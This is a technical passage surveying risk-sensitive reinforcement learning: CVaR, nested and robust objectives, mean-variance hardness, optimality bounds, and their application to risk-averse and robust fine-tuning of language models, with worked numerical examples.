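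In practice, the algorithm did well on the machine replacement problem. When the transition model had five unknown parameters, the cost of its policies under the true model was close to 5.98, the lowest possible. Policies from the older method of Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem had costs within 0.5% of these.

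## Can the problem be recast so that the best policy is within reach?

For static CVaR, an algorithm can reach the best policy if the agent tracks how much of a cost budget remains. With a fixed threshold, the problem is then an ordinary expected-cost problem with more states, and the only non-convexity that the risk measure adds is in the search over the threshold. For nested CVaR, gradient descent can reach the best policy if the risk measure applies to each action separately. Both changes have drawbacks, which can include a much larger state space, rounding error or an objective that no longer describes the total cost.

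### Fixing the threshold first

The threshold formula defines CVaR as a minimum over t, and planning adds a minimum over policies. The two minimisations can change places, so

min over π of CVaRα(Z) = min over t of { t + (1/α) · min over π of E[(Z − t)₊] }.

In *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (2011), Bäuerle and Ott showed how to solve the inner problem of minimising the expected overrun of a budget t. Whether a cost adds to the overrun depends on how much the agent has already spent, so they add the remaining budget b to the state. It starts at t, and a cost of c changes it to (b − c)/γ, where dividing by γ converts the remainder into the next period's units. With γ = 0.9, a budget of 5 and a cost of 1 leave 4.44. In the enlarged process, the expected overrun is an ordinary expected cost, which dynamic programming can minimise. The resulting policy is deterministic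 and depends on the past only through b.

For arms A and B at α = 0.5, the lowest value as a function of t has the two local minima found earlier, 0.4 at t = 0 and 0.5 at t = 0.5, so gradient steps in t can end at the worse one. But t is a single number with a known range, so a program can try a grid of values and keep the best. With a spacing of 0.1 between 0 and 1, it solves eleven ordinary problems and returns arm B. In general, a grid with spacing δ finds a policy whose CVaR is within δ of the lowest. Some grid point lies at most δ above the best t, and moving up to it adds at most δ to the first term and never increases the second.

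A fixed threshold also keeps the agent's plans consistent over time. In an example from Bäuerle and Ott, an agent can wait for free or pay 0.5 once to be permanently safe. Each wait has a 50% chance of leading to a state that costs 1 per period. With two periods, γ = 0.4 and α = 0.5, "wait twice" and "wait, then pay" both have a CVaR of 0.4, because the worst half of outcomes are those where the first wait went badly. But if the first wait goes well and the agent recalculates CVaR for the remaining period, waiting has a CVaR of 0 and paying has a CVaR of 0.5, so the agent would abandon "wait, then pay". An agent that keeps its original threshold and updates only the budget never has a reason to abandon its plan.

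### Why the best policy needs a memory

*A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) extends the reduction to all optimised certainty equivalents. The agent incurs a penalty only at the last step, when ℓ is applied to the difference between its total cost and its budget.

They also construct a small problem in which no policy without memory is optimal. When the problem is converted to costs, the first step costs 1 or 0 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. At the second step, a safe action costs 1, and a risky action costs 1.5 with probability 0.25 and nothing otherwise. With α = 0.25, CVaR is the average total cost over the worst quarter of outcomes. An agent that always plays safe has a total of 2 or 1, so its CVaR is 2. If it always takes the risk, the worst quarter consists of totals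 of 2.5 and 1.5 in equal parts, and CVaR is again 2. Randomising between the two actions without memory cannot lower CVaR, because CVaR is concave in the mixture. The best policy takes the risk after a cost of 1 and plays safe after a cost of 0, which gives a CVaR of 1.75.

With a budget of t = 1, minimizing the average overrun leads to these choices. A first cost of 1 leaves nothing, so the safe action overruns by 1 for certain and the risky one by 0.375 on average. After a first cost of 0, the safe action uses exactly what is left, while the risky one could overrun by 0.5.

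| Threshold t | Best action after a cost of 1 | Best action after a cost of 0 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Risky | Risky | 2.75 |
| 1 | Risky | Safe | 1.75 |
| 1.5 | Risky | Either | 2 |
| 1.83 | Either | Either | 2.17 |
| 2 | Safe | Either | 2 |

A second local minimum, at t = 2, has the same value as the memoryless policies. When Wang, Liang and colleagues trained neural networks on this problem, CVaR first levelled off at that value after about 2,000 steps, then reached the optimum after about 8,000.

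Entropic risk needs no budget if there is no discounting. The exponential of a sum is a product, so past costs multiply the value of every available action by the same factor and do not change how the actions rank.

### A global guarantee for a gradient method

When an algorithm adjusts the policy and the threshold together, "always A" with t = 0.5 is still a local minimum, as an earlier example showed, because the policy there uses the same probability θ for every threshold. Bhandari and Russo's two-state example had a similar defect, since the agent had to choose "right" with the same probability in both states. Once the budget is part of the state, the policy can play A at t = 0.5 and B at t = 0. If the agent then picks t = 0 with probability q and t = 0.5 otherwise, the objective is 0.5 − 0.1q, which falls steadily as the agent shifts towards the better choice, t = 0.

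For this to work, the policy must already have learned what to do at thresholds it does not currently pick. Wang, Liang and colleagues therefore train it with the starting budget set to a threshold drawn uniformly from a finite set. After each update, they choose the threshold with the lowest estimated risk. This is the same remedy as spreading the starting states in an ordinary problem. They assume that the total cost can take only finitely many values so that the set can include them all, since the best threshold is always one of them.

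Their convergence theorem bounds the optimality gap, not the gradient. With total costs between 0 and 1, episodes of H steps, N possible totals and exact values, natural policy gradient has an average CVaR gap of order

N · H / (αK)

after K updates. For N = 20, H = 10 and α = 0.05, this is 4,000/K, so about 400,000 updates bring the average gap down to 0.01, ignoring constants. The factor N is there because training controls only the average error over the starting budgets, and the whole error could fall on the one budget that matters. If the value estimates contain errors, the bound also includes twice their average, multiplied by N.

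A second theorem guarantees that, with exact values, an upper bound on the risk of the policy with its chosen budget never rises from one training update to the next. The bound is the lowest sum of a starting budget and the expected penalty from that budget. The true risk can still rise and fall below the bound. As stated, the theorem assumes only that the average over starting budgets improves, so the result from the budget that sets the bound could get worse. Natural policy gradient with exact values avoids this problem because each update improves the policy from every state and budget.

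An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities also has to explore. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2023) combines the budget with a bonus for rarely tried actions. If total costs lie between 0 and 1, this method brings the average CVaR gap down to ε after order |S||A|/(α²ε²) episodes. The paper also proves that in the worst case every algorithm needs at least order |S||A|/(αε²) episodes, so greater risk aversion (smaller α) slows worst-case learning even for an algorithm that can't get stuck in local minima. With a thousand states, two actions, α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the method's bound is 80 million episodes and the lower bound is 4 million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

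### How many budgets?

When costs can take any value, so can the budget, and an algorithm has to round it. Wang, Kallus and Sun round each step's cost to a multiple of η and solve the problem for every budget on that grid. They allow for an error of Hη/α in the CVaR, but Hη is enough, because changing every total by at most Hη changes the CVaR by at most Hη. For H = 10, α = 0.05 and an error of 0.01, the grid has about 1,000 budgets under the Hη bound, compared with 20,000 under theirs. The size of the original state space is multiplied by the number of budgets.

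Processes that never end cause another difficulty. In Bäuerle and Ott's formulation, no individual step has a cost, because the penalty comes only at the end. The update rule sets each state's value to the discounted average of the values that follow, so value iteration that starts from zero everywhere stays at zero. The method converges to the right answer from a starting function of a particular shape, but a neural network or a standard learning algorithm would not keep to that shape.

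Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, remove the difficulty by charging each overrun when it happens. With costs in place of their rewards, a step that costs c when the remaining budget is b has a charge of

(c − b)₊ − (−b)₊.

This charge is zero while the budget lasts, and equals the full cost once the budget has run out. With a budget of 3, no discounting and costs of 1, 1, 2 and 1, the charges are 0, 0, 1 and 1. They add up to the final overrun of 2, which the older method would charge all at once. The new update rule is a contraction, so each application shrinks the distance between any two bounded value functions to at most γ times what it was. Value iteration therefore converges to the correct value function from any bounded starting point.

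The method rounds the budget to a grid at each step. Muni and colleagues round down in one run and up in another, which gives a lower and an upper bound on the best achievable CVaR. Each bound is off by at most γΔ/((1 − γ)α), where Δ is the grid spacing. For γ = 0.9, α = 0.05 and costs of at most 1, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 with this formula takes about 36,000 budgets per state. The factor 1/α is probably unnecessary here too. In a small grid world with craters, they used 5,000 budgets, and the agent took longer, safer routes as α fell.

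The larger state space does not require proportionally more experience, because the agent knows how a cost changes the budget and can use a single observed transition to update the values for all budgets. One run also covers every risk level, because the algorithm stores the best action for each state and budget. A user can then pick the starting budget that suits a given α.

### Why tracking a risk level fails

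In 2015, Chow and colleagues used the worst-case form of CVaR to replace the stored budget, which can range as widely as the total cost, with a risk level between 0 and 1. An adversary divides the level α among the possible next states, and the algorithm evaluates the remaining cost in each state at the level that state receives. Several later methods built on this idea before Hau and colleagues found decision problems in 2023 where the approach returns a suboptimal policy. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) traces the failure to an error in evaluating the policy.

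The two arms can show the error. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent must choose between A and B or simply pays 0.25, and let α = 0.5. The CVaR of the whole gamble is 0.5 with arm A and 0.4 with arm B, so B is the right choice. In the method of Chow and colleagues, the adversary assigns a level y to the state with the arms and 1 − y to the other state. The value is

y · CVaR_y(arm) + 0.25(1 − y).

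The adversary would choose y = 1 against A and y = 0.2 against B. But the stored policy chooses its arm after seeing y. It plays B when y is above 0.4 and A when y is below that, so the adversary does best with y = 0.4, where the value is 0.35. No policy has a CVaR that low, because a real agent never observes y and has to choose its arm without knowing which outcomes will be worst. The two arms tie at y = 0.4, so the algorithm may return A, which has a true CVaR of 0.5.

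Godbout and Durand prove that, for deterministic policies, the method never overstates a policy's risk but can understate it. They also give a problem in which no single policy that depends on the state and the risk level is optimal for every initial level. They recommend training a separate policy for each intended level. The stored table of Muni and colleagues is consistent with this result, because each α selects its own starting budget and therefore its own policy.

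### Applying risk to each action separately

The budget method lets the policy respond differently to each threshold. For nested risk, Luo and Delage's averaging convention gives each action a threshold of its own, because it computes each action's risk before averaging over the policy's random choice. For arms A and B the objective becomes

(1 − θ) · 0.5 + θ · 0.4 = 0.5 − 0.1θ,

and the hump between the arms disappears.

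The order matters because it determines what the adversary can change in the worst-case form. When the measure applies to each action separately, the adversary may multiply the probability of each next state by at most 1/α. These limits do not depend on the policy, so they form an sa-rectangular uncertainty set. Kitamura and colleagues' result for such sets then implies that every policy at a stationary point is optimal, as long as episodes can start in every state. Under the definition of Huang and colleagues, the adversary can also change how often the agent appears to take each action. If the policy chooses A and B with equal probability, the adversary raises the weight on A from 0.5 to 0.8 and gives no weight to B's successes, which produces a risk of 0.6. An adversary that cannot change the action probabilities can only reach 0.45.

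Dynamic programming for nested risk predates these results on gradient descent. *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2009) derived the equations, along with value iteration and policy iteration methods for solving them. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) applies an optimised certainty equivalent to each state-action pair. Some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is then optimal from every state, and value iteration converges to its value.

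They also calculate how many samples from a simulator are enough to find a nearly optimal policy. For CVaR, the number is of order |S||A|/(ε²(1 − γ)⁶α²), or 8 × 10¹¹ for a thousand states, two actions, γ = 0.9, α = 0.05 and ε = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms. No number of samples fixed in advance is enough if the penalty ℓ is infinite for some losses. This applies to the maximum possible cost, because a transition with a probability of one in a trillion can determine its value, and the samples would almost certainly miss that transition.

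### Expected conditional risk measures

Yu and Ying also obtain an ordinary average-cost problem, but with a different objective. They apply a weighted average of the mean and CVaR to the cost of each single step, given what the agent knew one step earlier, and then add up the expected values of these risks. To make this an ordinary problem, they let the agent choose the next step's threshold η together with its action, and they store η in the state. If λ is the weight on CVaR, a step with cost c and stored threshold η, in which the agent picks the next threshold η′, has a modified cost of

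(λ/α)(c − η)₊ + (1 − λ)c + γλη′.

The first step needs separate treatment because no threshold has been stored yet. Yu and Ying prove that natural policy gradient with softmax policies then converges to the global optimum of the problem with an added entropy term, which discourages the policy from settling on one action too early. Their results cover exact and estimated values and closely match those for ordinary costs. An earlier version of the paper proved global convergence for plain policy gradient with direct and softmax policies.

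The thresholds have to come from a finite grid. This causes no error if the costs take finitely many values. Otherwise, keeping the error to at most ε requires (1 + 1/α)λγ/((1 − γ)ε) grid intervals, which is 1,890 for α = 0.05, λ = 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. A problem with a thousand states and two actions then grows to about 1.9 million states with 3,782 actions each, or about seven billion state-action pairs. A finer grid increases the total work because each exact update has to process every pair. Yu and Ying argue that it adds no computational burden, but their argument covers only the number of updates, which hardly depends on the size of the problem. The entropy term also shifts the optimum slightly, and keeping that shift below 0.1 in this example would require a weight of about 0.001.

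The change of objective may matter more than the computation. Suppose an accident with probability 0.1 costs 10 in one period and another 10 in the next, without discounting. At α = 0.1, static and nested CVaR are both 20. Yu and Ying's objective counts the first payment as 10. By the time the second is due, the agent knows whether the accident happened, so that payment is no longer uncertain and counts only at its average of 1, for a total of 11. An optimal policy for this objective can therefore be a poor choice for someone who worries about long runs of losses.

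### When the threshold follows the policy

Long-run CVaR is the tail average of the cost of a single period. Fixing the threshold gives an ordinary average-cost problem in the original states, so the state doesn't need to include a budget. With known probabilities, a grid search over thresholds would find the lowest CVaR.

The learning algorithm of Wang, Cao and colleagues instead keeps moving the threshold towards that of the current policy. This avoids solving a separate problem for each threshold, but it makes the search local, so their convergence theorem is also only local. They suggest choosing the starting point with a rough model or trying several initial policies. In a test with two states and two actions, all 30 runs started from a greedy policy with a CVaR of 2.21 and identified the best of the four deterministic policies, which has a CVaR of 0.73. They also cite a method by Rojas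 and Lee (2025) that converges to the optimal CVaR, but it needs a uniqueness condition and requires the agent to update all actions with comparable frequency, so the agent can't phase out bad actions.

### Mean–variance planning

Variance fits the same scheme, because the mean plus κ times the variance is the minimum over t of E[Z + κ(Z − t)²]. For a fixed t, minimizing this expectation over policies is an ordinary problem once the state records the cost so far. But Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether some policy achieves a given mean with a variance below a given limit.

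Their proof uses the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums, which Li later used for robust planning. With probability 0.5 the episode ends immediately with a total of zero. Otherwise the agent visits one state per number and either adds that number to its total or subtracts it. The variance is zero only if the total is always zero, so a zero-variance policy exists exactly when an equal split does.

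The difficulty depends on how many different running totals the state may have to record. With 50 numbers of at most 1,000, there are at most 100,001 possible totals, and dynamic programming can handle them. With 50 numbers of 15 digits, there could be about 10¹⁵ totals, because each number can double the count. Mannor and Tsitsiklis give exact and approximate algorithms whose running time is polynomial in the size of the numbers, but not in their number of digits. In 2025, *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* still described the problem as lacking an efficient general method.

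A limit on the variance also changes what the best policy looks like. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0, another gives a reward with mean 1 and variance 1, and the variance may not exceed 0.5. The only deterministic policy within the limit always takes the first action and gets no reward. A policy that takes the second action a quarter of the time also stays within the limit, and its average reward is 0.25. Over several steps, an agent that has done unexpectedly well may take losses on purpose to bring its total back towards the average.

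Planning is even harder when the agent can't remember its total. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that for policies that depend only on the state and the time, the problem is NP-hard even when all the numbers are small. Their construction resembles Kitamura and colleagues' construction for linked transition models. The agent lands on a random clause of a logical formula, picks one of the clause's variables and receives 1 or −1. In that variable's state, it chooses to receive either 1 or −1, and must use the same rule whichever clause it came from. A rule that always brings the total to zero exists only if the formula is satisfiable. An agent that remembered its total could always cancel the first reward by choosing the opposite sign.

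## How can a policy be judged when the theorem promises only stationarity?

Comparing a policy's risk, measured on new episodes, with a lower bound on the risk of every policy limits how far that policy can be from the best one. Neither number depends on the gradient or on how the search found the policy. Restarts, warm starts and gradually tightening α make a good result more likely, but each can fail even on a problem with two actions. For language models, most assumptions of the convergence theorems fail, and the measured risk is often the only evidence available.

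### Lower bounds from easier problems

A policy's CVaR is never below its average cost, because the worst outcomes cost at least as much as the rest. The lowest average cost of any policy is therefore a lower bound on the lowest CVaR. For the earlier arms A (a certain cost of 0.5) and B (a cost of 1 with probability 0.2), the lowest average is 0.2. If a search ends at A, which has a CVaR of 0.5 at α = 0.5, the bound shows that it is at most 0.3 from the optimum, while the true gap is 0.1.

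The bound is loose when bad outcomes are unavoidable. Suppose every policy has a 5% chance of an accident that costs 1, and no cost can exceed 1. Every policy then has a CVaR of 1 at α = 0.05, but the lowest average cost may be only 0.05. The bound would then allow a gap of 0.95 even for an optimal policy.

The earlier grid search over thresholds gives a sharper bound. With thresholds spaced 0.1 apart, the lowest value it finds for A and B is 0.4, so no policy has a CVaR below 0.3 and the gap for A is at most 0.2. This bound also holds for policies that remember past costs. In the earlier two-step problem, remembering the first cost lowered the best CVaR from 2 to 1.75, so even the best policy without memory would seem to have a gap of 0.25.

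For robust objectives, a policy's worst-case cost is at least its cost under any one model, so the optimal cost for any single model is a lower bound on the robust optimum. In the toll-road example, this bound equals the robust optimum, so it gives the exact optimality gap for "always toll".

This bound is loose when the models conflict. In the earlier example of two conflicting cost tables, each table has an optimum of 0, but the robust optimum is 0.5. Averaging the tables gives a tight bound in this example, because the worst-case cost is at least the average cost, which is 0.5 for every policy. With several transition models, however, minimising the average cost can be NP-hard. In the construction from logical formulas, every single-model optimum is zero whether or not the formula is satisfiable, so the single-model bounds cannot show whether any policy improves on random guessing.

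All these bounds require the exact optimum of an ordinary problem, or something provably below it. Dynamic programming supplies it when the states are few and the probabilities known. Training a neural network on the average cost does not, because the policy it finds may itself be above the optimum. A table of values V can serve instead. If

V(s) ≤ c(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s, a) V(s′)

for every state and action, then V(s) is at most the cost of any policy from s. But someone has to check the inequality everywhere, which is impractical when the states are pieces of text.

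### Restarts

With arms A and B, a search that starts from a uniformly random probability θ of choosing B ends at A with probability 0.625. Ten independent searches all end at A about 0.9% of the time. Otherwise, at least one ends at B, and comparing the CVaRs of the ten results identifies it.

This calculation depends on how the starting points are distributed. Neural networks usually start with nearly equal action probabilities. If the difference between the two softmax scores is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, θ exceeds 0.625 only when the difference is above 0.51, or 5.1 standard deviations, which happens about once in six million starts.

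Plateaus are harder to avoid. In the bandit of Huang and colleagues, ten uniform starts all land on the plateau 26% of the time at α = 0.1 and 88% of the time at α = 0.01. Success also becomes less likely as the number of decisions grows. If an agent faces ten separate choices between A and B, and the objective is the average of the ten CVaRs, a uniform start leads to the right arm in all ten only about once in 18,000 attempts.

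### Starting from the average-cost optimum

The best policy for the ordinary objective is a natural starting point because that objective is easier to optimise. This works for A and B, since B has both the lower average and the lower CVaR. If B instead costs 1 with probability 0.3, its average is still lower, at 0.3 against 0.5, but its CVaR rises to 0.6, so A is the right choice. Near B the objective is 1 − 0.4θ, which increases as θ falls. Gradient descent therefore stays at B, although it would have reached A from a start with equal probabilities.

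If costs are never negative, CVaR is at most the average cost divided by α, so the average-cost optimum has a CVaR of at most 1/α times the lowest possible. This factor is 2 at α = 0.5 and 100 at α = 0.01. It is sensible to run both kinds of start and keep the better result, because starting from equal probabilities leads to A in the second problem and starting from the average-cost optimum leads to B in the first.

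### Tightening α gradually

Gradually tightening α starts by optimizing the average cost, so it can fail the same way a warm start does. If the early phase lasts long enough, the policy settles on the riskier version of arm B and stays there. Greenberg and colleagues describe the schedule in their soft-risk method as heuristic.

Researchers have also applied the method to language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns from human comparisons to score responses, and a policy gradient method then adjusts the language model to raise those scores. A penalty discourages large departures from the original model. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) started with a model already trained on examples of positive or non-toxic text. They trained on every response at first, then dropped a growing share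 of the best-scoring ones until only the worst fraction α remained.

In one task, GPT-2 had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. On the most negative prompts, the average sentiment score was −0.44 after this training, against −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −2.61 for the original model. The standard deviations of the first two scores over three training seeds were 0.51 and 0.37, so the advantage over RLHF is uncertain. In two toxicity tasks, the advantage was large compared with the variation between seeds. The film-review model also became slightly worse at predicting positive reviews, with a perplexity of 47.4 instead of 44.3.

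These results are stronger evidence for the whole procedure than for the schedule. Chaudhary and colleagues compare four schedules, all of which tighten α gradually, so it remains unclear whether training at the final α from the start would have done worse.

### Which assumptions hold for language models?

A language model chooses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far.

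| Assumption | Does it hold in language-model training? |
|---|---|
| Smooth objective with known constant L | No. CVaR and worst cases have kinks, and nobody knows L for a large network |
| Unbiased gradient estimates with bounded variance | Partly. Capping scores and response lengths helps, but common algorithms use biased estimates |
| Coverage of all states | No. Every episode starts from a prompt |
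| Exact worst case | For reweighting a batch of prompts, yes. For unknown future users, no |

Coverage fails by the widest margin. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens, so even a uniform start over all of them would make the gradient domination constant D too large to be useful. Treating a whole response as a single action leaves only the prompts to cover, but the best policy's probability for a response can still be far higher than the current policy's. If the best policy nearly always gives a response that the current one gives once in a million attempts, the ratio of the two probabilities is about a million.

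### Robustness to new prompts

In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) train for the worst distribution of prompts within a distance ρ of the training distribution. They measure distance by total variation, the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. With ten equally likely examples and ρ = 0.2, the worst case drops the two examples with the lowest losses and gives the one with the highest loss three times its original weight. A standard solver finds these weights for each batch.

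This kind of robustness causes comparatively little trouble. If a whole response counts as one action, the robust problem has a single decision, so the worst-case cost is convex in the response probabilities. The penalty for departing from the original model is also convex. Any bad stationary points must therefore come from how the network produces those probabilities.

Mandal and colleagues show that when the reward model is linear in fixed features, the robust loss is convex, and order 1/ε² updates with batches of order 1/ε² (up to logarithms) bring it within order ε of the minimum. For policies whose scores are linear in fixed features, natural policy gradient reaches the same accuracy with a number of updates that grows only with log(1/ε), using batches of order 1/ε⁴. This result also assumes that the current policy overlaps with the best one. For non-convex reward models such as neural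 networks, they can guarantee only a stationary point unless the problem has extra structure.

The experiments used a reweighted form of PPO (proximal policy optimisation) instead of natural policy gradient, which means the policy theorem doesn't cover the algorithm tested. PPO is the usual algorithm for language models and limits how far each update can move the policy. The experiments also included a robust form of DPO (direct preference optimisation), which learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model. The table gives scores for a 2-billion-parameter model on two datasets not used in training.

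| Training | HHH Alignment | MT Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 66.9 | 59.9 |
| Robust PPO, ρ = 0.1 | 68.1 | 61.6 |
| Robust PPO, ρ = 0.2 | 66.2 | 59.5 |
| Standard DPO | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| Robust DPO, ρ = 0.4 | 68.5 | 64.4 |
| Robust DPO, ρ = 0.8 | 70.6 | 63.5 |
| Robust DPO, ρ = 1 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

The gains are modest and depend on ρ, and the best value of ρ differs between the two datasets. Someone who picks ρ from these scores needs another dataset to evaluate the choice. Too much robustness harmed reward models. Their average accuracy on RewardBench was 72.3% with standard training, 72.9% at ρ = 0.2 and 46.4% at ρ = 1, where the adversary can put all the weight on the hardest example.

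These are also averages over particular new datasets, whereas the method optimises a robust objective. An evaluator could estimate that objective by applying the same worst-case weights to held-out prompts.

### When a small gradient means uniform failure

Even the ordinary objective can have a tiny gradient where a language model performs badly. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that for each prompt the norm of the gradient is at most

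6 L_out Γ · σ^(2/3),

where L_out is the length of the response, Γ limits how strongly the network's scores react to its parameters, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own responses. If all the likely responses are equally bad, σ is close to zero and so is the gradient. Reducing σ by a factor of 1,000 reduces the bound by a factor of 100.

Three of the seven datasets in a text-generation benchmark contained many such prompts. On one of them, NarrativeQA, where the model answers questions about stories, reinforcement learning alone reached a test reward of 0.12, compared with 0.54 when it followed a phase of supervised learning from example answers. Higher learning rates, more random sampling and a bonus for randomness did not raise the training reward. A shorter supervised phase, with 1% of the labelled examples and 40% of the steps, still led to 96% of the final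 reward reached with the full phase.

Poor exploration, where a model never samples a good response and so cannot learn from it, does not fully explain the slow learning. Razin and colleagues tested this with classification tasks that have few possible answers, so they could compute the gradient exactly. Learning was still extremely slow on inputs with a small σ. In a simplified linear model, they prove that reinforcement learning needs at least order 1/σ² time, while supervised learning needs at most order log(1/σ). For σ = 0.001, these bounds are one million and about seven, ignoring constants.

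An accurate reward model doesn't solve the problem. Accuracy depends only on how the model ranks responses, so a model that scores a good response 0.501 and a bad one 0.500 ranks them correctly but produces almost no gradient. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that as the reward variance shrinks, the time needed for a fixed improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3. Higher derivatives vanish along with the gradient, so a curvature test would not detect the failure. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a less accurate reward with more variance sometimes worked better than training on the true reward.

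Later work has counted how often the signal disappears in GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several responses to a prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. If each of g responses is right with probability p, the chance that all are right or all are wrong is

pᵍ + (1 − p)ᵍ,

and in either case the reward contributes no gradient. For eight responses this is 66% at p = 0.05, and also 66% at p = 0.95. A zero gradient therefore doesn't distinguish a prompt that the model has nearly mastered from one where it nearly always fails.

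*EP-GRPO* (2026) reports groups with no variation in 58.8% of 16,882 training steps on mathematics problems. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late, though part of that rise could reflect problems the model had learned to solve. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that the share peaked at 85% during training. According to *VeriGate* (2026), the harmful cases are the hard prompts, many of which still received no reward after a full pass through the training data.

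Under CVaR, a tail barrier can remove the signal even when the rewards within a group differ.

### Comparing policies trained at different levels

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train a single language model that takes α as an input, so that a user can choose the level of caution later. Their convergence theorem guarantees only a stationary point, with an error that shrinks as 1/√T, where T is the number of updates. A second theorem bounds the optimality gap at values of α between those used in training, but it assumes that the policy is already within ε of the optimum at each training value, which stationarity does not establish.

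They therefore rely on measurement. After training a 70-million-parameter model at five α levels from 0.1 to 0.9, they measured CVaR at four other levels, with five seeds. At α = 0.2, the model's harmfulness cost was −8.54 (lower is better), compared with −8.58 for a model trained specifically for that level and 2.83 for the original model.

Measurements like these can also reveal a poor stationary point. The lowest risk measured at a given level is an upper bound on the optimum, up to sampling error, so a policy with higher risk at that level is suboptimal by at least the difference. Over the worst 80% of responses, a model trained for α = 0.9 had a cost of −8.74, while a more cautious model trained for α = 0.1 had a lower cost of −9.14, even though 0.8 is much closer to the first model's target. This suggests that the first model reached a bad local minimum but doesn't prove it, because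 the comparison was made at α = 0.8 rather than 0.9 and the training objective also included a penalty for departing from the original model.

Liu and colleagues compute CVaR over the responses to each prompt and then average over prompts, whereas Chaudhary and colleagues select the worst responses from a batch with many prompts and report results on the worst prompts. The two methods therefore focus on different tails. Suppose 10% of prompts always lead to a cost of 1, and the rest do so 5% of the time. At α = 0.1, the average of the per-prompt CVaRs is 0.55, but the CVaR of all responses together is 1. If the easier prompts never led to a cost of 1, the average would fall to 0.1, but the CVaR of all responses would still be 1.

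### Measuring the tail

The gradient norm measures how quickly the objective changes near a policy, not how high the policy's risk is. Wang, Liang and colleagues prove a bound on risk that never rises during training, but even such a bound compares a policy only with earlier ones. Running the final policy on fresh episodes shows how bad its worst outcomes are and allows a direct comparison with any other policy tested the same way.

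By the threshold formula, the expected value of t + (Z − t)₊/α is at least the CVaR for any fixed t. An evaluator can therefore avoid underestimating the CVaR on average by choosing t from one set of episodes and averaging this expression over a second set. Sorting one sample and averaging its worst fraction α tends to give too low a figure, because it uses the threshold that minimises the expression for that sample. Picking the best of ten restarts causes a similar bias, so the evaluator also needs new episodes to assess the chosen policy.

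The measurement requires many episodes when α is small. If costs lie between 0 and 1 and t is where the tail begins, the standard error after n episodes is at most √((1 − α)/(αn)) for α up to 0.5.

| α | Episodes that guarantee a standard error of 0.02 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,500 |
| 0.1 | 22,500 |
| 0.05 | 47,500 |
| 0.01 | 247,500 |

Many problems need fewer episodes, but a small sample can miss the outcomes that matter most. A disaster with a probability of 0.001 and a cost of 1 adds 0.1 to the CVaR at α = 0.01 if nothing else goes wrong. There is a 37% chance that it won't occur in a test of 1,000 episodes. Even 3,000 episodes without a disaster rule out only probabilities above about 0.001, with 95% confidence. If costs have no upper limit, no fixed number of episodes is enough without further assumptions. An evaluator who controls the test conditions can reduce the number of episodes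 needed by sampling dangerous conditions more often and reweighting the results.

Sometimes the cost scale provides the lower bound. In a test with prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, Liu and colleagues' model had an average toxicity score of 0.105 over the worst fifth of its responses. The score is a probability, so no policy can average below zero, and this one is at most about 0.105 above the lowest possible average for that classifier and those prompts. This bound doesn't account for the quality of the text.

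The measured CVaR also depends on the classifier. If 1% of responses are harmful and the classifier scores half of those as harmless, the measured CVaR at α = 0.01 is 0.5 instead of 1. Liu and colleagues used a second language model as a judge to reduce this dependence, but its pairwise comparisons cover all responses, not only the worst. They suggest that people could score several responses to each prompt and average the lowest scores. At α = 0.05 with 20 responses per prompt, that average would be a single score, and 500 prompts would need 10,000 human ratings.
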